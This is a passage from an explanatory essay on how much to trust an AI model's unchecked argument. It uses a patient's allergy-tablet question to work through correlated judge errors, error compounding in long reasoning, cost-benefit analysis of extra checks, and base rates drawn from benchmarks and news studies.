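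Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. When nine independent judges of the same quality all agreed, they would be right 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so the models may do better on clearer cases.

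More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With random choice, they would have agreed a third of the time. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

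The overlap in models' errors also depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that every model gave a wrong answer on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics test. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models gave the right answer. A second model therefore has a chance of exposing the first one's mistake, though the reader still has to work out which model to believe.

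The patient will usually get a more independent check from a different method, such as reading the laboratory's instructions for the test, which don't depend on what either model learned in training.

### Long arguments

The 80% should come from arguments of about the same length, because a long argument has more places to go wrong. Suppose an argument has 20 necessary steps, each 99% reliable. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is correct is

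$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this calculation around to find how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to a given level. If each step has a chance *p* of being right, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s* is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If each step in an argument is 99% reliable, the argument can have about 22 steps before the chance that all are correct falls to 80%. At 99.9% reliability, it can have about 223. A small improvement in the reliability of each step therefore makes much longer arguments usable.

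Errors in real arguments are often not independent, because one misunderstanding can spoil every step that relies on it. If a model misreads 1% of questions, gets all 20 steps wrong on those, and makes no mistakes on the rest, then each step is 99% reliable and so is the whole argument. If each step instead fails in a different 1% of arguments, only 80% of arguments are free of errors. These are the two extremes, so as long as every step is 99% reliable, between 80% and 99% of 20-step arguments will be free of errors.

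A bigger problem is that some steps may be less reliable than others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models' accuracy changes over a long task. If the first ten steps are each 99% reliable and the last ten only 95%, the chance that all 20 are right is about 54%.

Checking along the way makes a long chain of reasoning more reliable. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through a 196-step calculation in which later steps depended on earlier ones. If each step were 99% reliable and no errors were caught, the chance of completing the calculation correctly would be about 14%. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by repeating the basic operations and comparing the results. If a model does every step three times and takes the majority answer, and its errors are independent, each step becomes about 99.97% reliable and the chance of success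 rises to about 94%.

An argument with a faulty step can still reach a true conclusion, so the 82% is not the chance that the conclusion is true. The figure also doesn't apply to an argument that gives several separate reasons for its conclusion, any one of which would be enough.

### When another check is worth its cost

The patient's argument has passed one check, and he is now 93% confident that he can keep taking his tablets. He puts the money, time and trouble of another independent check of the same quality at 20. If he wrongly rejects the argument, he spends a week sneezing needlessly, which he counts as a loss of 100. If he wrongly accepts it, the tablets spoil the test.

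The check is worth its cost if the errors it is expected to prevent cost more than the check itself plus the right arguments it is expected to reject:

$$0.07 \times 0.70 \times L \;>\; 20 + 0.93 \times 0.05 \times 100$$

*L* is the cost of acting on an error. The right side is 20 + 4.65 = 24.65. If a spoiled test leads to the wrong treatment and costs 1,000, the left side is 49, so he should check. If the laboratory will repeat the test at a cost of 100, the left side is 4.9, so he shouldn't check. The two sides are equal when an error costs about 503.

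This assumes that he would otherwise act on the argument. He could also ignore it and stop taking the tablets. The next table compares his average gain or loss with what would happen if he did that:

| Cost of acting on an error | Act now | Check, then act if the argument passes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +86 | +66 | Act now |
| 1,000 | +23 | +47 | Check |
| 2,000 | −47 | +26 | Check |
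| 5,000 | −257 | −37 | Stop taking the tablets |

For example, acting now gains 100 in 93% of cases and loses 1,000 in 7%, for an average gain of 93 − 70 = 23. If the loss from an error is 5,000 instead, one more check of this quality isn't good enough, and he should stop taking the tablets unless he can find a better check, such as calling the laboratory.

A second check is worth less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If it catches only 30% of the remaining errors, it reduces the expected loss by 0.07 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 21. That is less than 24.65, so paying for it would be a mistake even with 1,000 at stake.

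### Where the starting rate comes from

The best source for the starting rate is a recent test of the same system on similar questions, graded by people or programs that have the right answers. Another model is a poor substitute for these graders. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

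Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in fields such as health, law and business. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67. So it gets about 12% wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Someone with a full answer from it can therefore start with about 87% confidence that the answer is correct, since 79/(79 + 12) is about 0.87.

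Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model *didn't* get right. For Claude Fable 5.2 that is about 12 out of 21, or 57%, although only 12% of all its answers are wrong. Someone who took the 57% as the chance that an answer is wrong would repeat the patient's original mistake with the 90%, which was to apply a figure to the wrong group.

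For written proofs of research-level mathematics, the error rate is higher. In First Proof's October 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra got three of the ten problems wrong, an error rate of 30%. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, since a system with a true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly have got three wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that "correct" in this test includes proofs with minor, easily fixed errors.

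How far to rely on an argument also depends on whether the system that wrote it could decline to answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Siege solved three of the ten problems and declined five. Of the five solutions it submitted, 60% were correct. For judging one of those solutions, 60% is a better starting estimate than the 30% it solved across all ten problems.

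*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that seven of ten problems in First Proof's previous test, in June 2026, received at least one passing solution. That figure combines the successes of four systems, so it doesn't mean that a proof from any one of them had a 70% chance of being right.

Even on one subject, the error rate can depend heavily on the system. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported on a study of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude did badly even though its maker, Anthropic, also makes the top-scoring model on Artificial Analysis' factual questions. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have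 been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the researchers said they got similar results on the web version.

The definition of an error matters too. In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) reported in September on another study, which found that nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. A voter who needs every step of a procedure should count an incomplete answer as wrong, but one who only wants the election date needn't.

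A single model's error rate can also vary widely between types of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial worlds whose facts are known. On 12 of its hardest settings, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average error rate of 19.5%, but its rate on individual settings ranged from 0% to 46.7%.

Old figures can mislead in either direction. When Artificial Analysis launched its factual test in November 2025, the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It is now 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of conversations about stroke care, OpenAI's GPT-5 made four errors in October 2025, one of them critical, and GPT-5.5 made none in June 2026.

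Other errors have hardly become rarer. Models that write code sometimes name software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can publish a harmful package under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five recent models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The best of them did no better than the best model of 2024.

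A count of the errors found so far does not give the error rate. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 719 mathematics manuscripts in October and within days had revised more than a dozen and removed three over a sign error. Those three are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but mathematicians had hardly begun to read the rest.

If nobody has published a suitable test, a reader can run a small one. The patient could ask the model 30 questions about preparing for medical tests and compare its answers with hospital leaflets. If it gets 24 right, his estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 61% to 92%. After one check of the quality described earlier, the range rises to 83% to 97%. If he would make the same decision at both ends of the range, he doesn't need a better estimate.

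### When an unchecked argument is enough

A reader can reasonably rely on an unchecked argument if they have a suitable starting rate for how often such arguments are right, and if a mistake would do little harm compared with the benefit of being right. If the rate is 80%, acting on the argument helps on average only when the harm from an error is less than four times the benefit of a right argument. Even then, an easy check may be a better choice. A reader can accept more risk if a mistake will show up before it does harm. Someone who uses a model's argument to choose a search term will soon see whether the search works, while the patient may never learn that his tablets spoiled the test.

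The starting rate also has to suit the conclusion. If a model answers 80% of ordinary mathematical questions correctly, the reader should still start much lower than 80% for its supposed proof of a famous conjecture, because most claims to have proved one have been false. Passing a proof checker can outweigh even a very low starting rate, because the checker accepts almost no false proofs.

How the reader got the argument also matters. Suppose the patient hopes to keep taking his tablets and asks the model the same question in five separate conversations. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 67% chance that at least one is wrong. If he keeps asking until he gets the answer he wants, the argument he ends up with deserves less than 80% confidence.

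Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, want AI systems to show competence in each field, keep their knowledge up to date and present their claims in a way that lets people prove them wrong. They suggest that a system should state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. The patient can ask the model for these conditions. If it replies that its answer assumes a blood test, not a skin test, he can check his appointment letter.

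Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but that chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Some answers also changed from one day to the next.

A reader should therefore be reluctant to rely on an unchecked argument in these cases:

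- **The facts may have changed.** A figure, price, law or medical guideline could be newer than the model's information.
- **The rules are local.** The patient's laboratory may have its own instructions about allergy tablets.
- **The answer changes.** If the model reaches opposite conclusions when he rephrases the question, at least one of its arguments is wrong.
- **Everything depends on a premise he can't trace.** Sound steps don't help if the model invented the figure they start from.
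- **The argument conflicts with something he has good reason to believe.** If his appointment letter says to stop all allergy tablets, he should call the clinic before he takes another one.
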